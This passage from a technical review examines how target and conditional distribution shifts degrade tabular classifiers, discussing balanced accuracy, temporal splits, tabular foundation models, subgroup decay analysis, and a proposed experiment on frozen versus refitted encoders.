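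| Death in intensive care | 81.4 | 82.6 | 59.8 | 64.8 |
| Childhood lead | 50.0 | 62.8 | 47.9 | 61.7 |
| Diabetes | 65.0 | 74.2 | 59.3 | 62.5 |

A simple neural network improved even more on HELOC, from 53.2% to 65.8% in balanced accuracy.

However, a pure target shift doesn't change a frozen classifier's balanced accuracy, because this metric gives both classes equal weight. A low score must have another cause, such as a cut-off that misses too many cases of the rarer class. AdapTable's estimate starts by dividing each probability by its label's share of the training data, which adjusts the probabilities as if the classes were equally common. For a calibrated model, this adjustment gives the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy. The improvement on childhood lead might therefore have appeared on the training data too.

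These results show that the cut-offs were poor, but they are weaker evidence that changed proportions caused the losses. RLSbench gives clearer evidence because Garg and colleagues changed the proportions deliberately, and reweighting a model's output then raised plain accuracy on both tabular data sets.

### Data that change over time

A bank usually trains on past payments and predicts later ones, so shifts over time matter more to it than shifts between states. Roth measured the effect of shifts over time by training on earlier rows and testing on later ones, then repeating the procedure with the same numbers of rows in random order. Because the numbers of rows match, any difference in AUC is due to the order of the data.

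On 14 data sets with genuine timestamps, AUC was on average 0.023 higher in random order. On 23 data sets where a column only appeared to record time, the difference was 0.002. On 92 sets of currency prices, which Roth used as a control, it was −0.006.

The difference averaged 0.023 but varied widely, and it was positive for only 57% of the 14 data sets. For credit card fraud, it was 0.12 on a sample of 20,000 rows but 0.013 on all 284,000. If the average includes the larger figure, replacing it with the smaller one would reduce the average to about 0.015.

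Target shift does not change the AUC of a fixed model, so it is unlikely to explain much of this effect. The features may have changed within each class, or neighbouring rows may be so similar that a random split leaks some of the test labels. The electricity-price data, for which Roth found a difference of 0.03, illustrates the second possibility. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) lists an electricity-market data set among 11 benchmarks with leaks.

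TabReD is a collection of eight large data sets from industry, covering tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times. Rubachev and colleagues compared four models on time-based and random splits of the same size. Performance was generally worse on later data and varied more between training runs. XGBoost's lead over neural networks shrank on six data sets, possibly because XGBoost had exploited similarities between neighbouring rows in the random splits. Rubachev and colleagues did not determine which kind of shift was responsible.

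Older benchmarks can't provide much more evidence. Of 100 data sets that Rubachev and colleagues reviewed, 53 could contain drift over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to test for it.

### Foundation models and generated images

*Empirical Evaluation Of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, July 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models, including TabICL and TabFM, on three TableShift tasks. AUC was between 0.003 and 0.060 lower on the deployment data. Models pretrained on real tables generally scored higher than those pretrained on synthetic ones, but were no more robust to the shifts.

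The childhood lead task had the largest losses in AUC, followed by HELOC and then voting. The boosted trees that Gardner and colleagues tested lost the most accuracy on HELOC, at 22.6 points, compared with 5.1 on childhood lead and 2.6 on voting. We would expect this different order if much of the accuracy loss on HELOC came from changed class proportions, which affect accuracy but not AUC.

Loza and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that label shift matters most. The label share changed by 31 points on HELOC and by only 5 on childhood lead, where the losses were larger. Chance may also have affected the childhood lead result. Kim and colleagues' F1 scores, combined with the change in label share, imply that only about 45 of the 1,476 children in the comparison set had high lead levels. An AUC based on so few cases has a standard error of about 0.04.

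*Beyond the Loss Curve* (Khorasani, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) separated the two shifts completely, though on images. The study trained a generative model for each of three classes (cats, dogs and wild animals) and used these models to produce test images, so that the class proportions could change while P(X|Y) stayed exactly the same. Accuracy stayed between 97.4% and 97.7%, even when the proportions went from equal to 70:20:10. Adding noise to the images, which changed P(X|Y) instead, reduced accuracy to about 77% at a similar statistical distance from the original data.

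But these classes hardly overlap, since the best possible classifier would misclassify only 0.23% of the images. When a classifier is about 97% accurate on every class, changing the class proportions can't have much effect. The bank's legitimate and fraudulent payments overlap heavily, and a target shift there caused a 20-point drop. The result of Khorasani and colleagues therefore applies to tables only where the features almost determine the label.

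### Tracing the loss to a subgroup

In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) present SHIFT, a method that tests whether a change in P(X) or P(Y|X) has made a model much worse for any sufficiently large subgroup. If so, it tests whether changes in a few variables could explain the decline.

They applied it to one of the pairs that Liu and colleagues studied, health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points overall, but by 19.4 points in a subgroup containing about half of the Louisiana residents. Demographic variables could explain the losses from both kinds of change. Retraining on all variables for everyone raised AUC from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating the model only for the affected subgroup and the demographic variables raised it to 0.748, though the two confidence intervals overlap.

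A second case shows that the cause can lie in the preprocessing. A model that predicted hospital readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy when Singh and colleagues moved it from an academic hospital to one that serves many poorer patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for the changes in both P(X) and P(Y|X). The two hospitals turned out to extract this number from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the change in P(X) no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup. Reweighting the classes would not have fixed this error, and refitting an encoder on new labels might have hidden it.

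### An experiment that would settle the question for encoders

None of these studies compares frozen, re-estimated and refitted encoders in the same pipelines under known shifts. A researcher could run this comparison on any large labelled table. Sampling the deployment rows by label alone creates a pure target shift. Keeping the label proportions fixed and sampling by another variable, such as region, within each label creates a conditional shift.

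The test should cover scalers, projections, target encoding and weight of evidence, and re-estimate only the encoders that don't use labels. It should also include versions with and without a refitted model, and with and without a correction for class proportions. Otherwise, a refitted encoder could score poorly only because the model was trained on the old codes. Comparing accuracy, AUC and log loss with those of a fully refitted pipeline would show how much of each drop in performance was repairable.

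No published study appears to have run this whole comparison. Garg and colleagues controlled the label proportions, but they compared adaptation methods. Burns and Steinhardt compared frozen and re-estimated statistics, but only in image networks.

For natural shifts, a simpler calculation would help to resolve the disagreement between the 2023 studies. Using deployment labels, the researcher adds the best single constant to the frozen model's log-odds and measures how much this reduces log loss. Dividing that reduction by the reduction from refitting the whole pipeline gives the share of the repairable loss that the constant removes. For the bank, this share is 100% after the target shift and about 1% after the conditional shift. A high share would show that the encoder can stay frozen, but it would not prove a pure target shift, because a covariate shift could have occurred as well. Researchers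 could use the public census data to calculate this share for hundreds of pairs of states.
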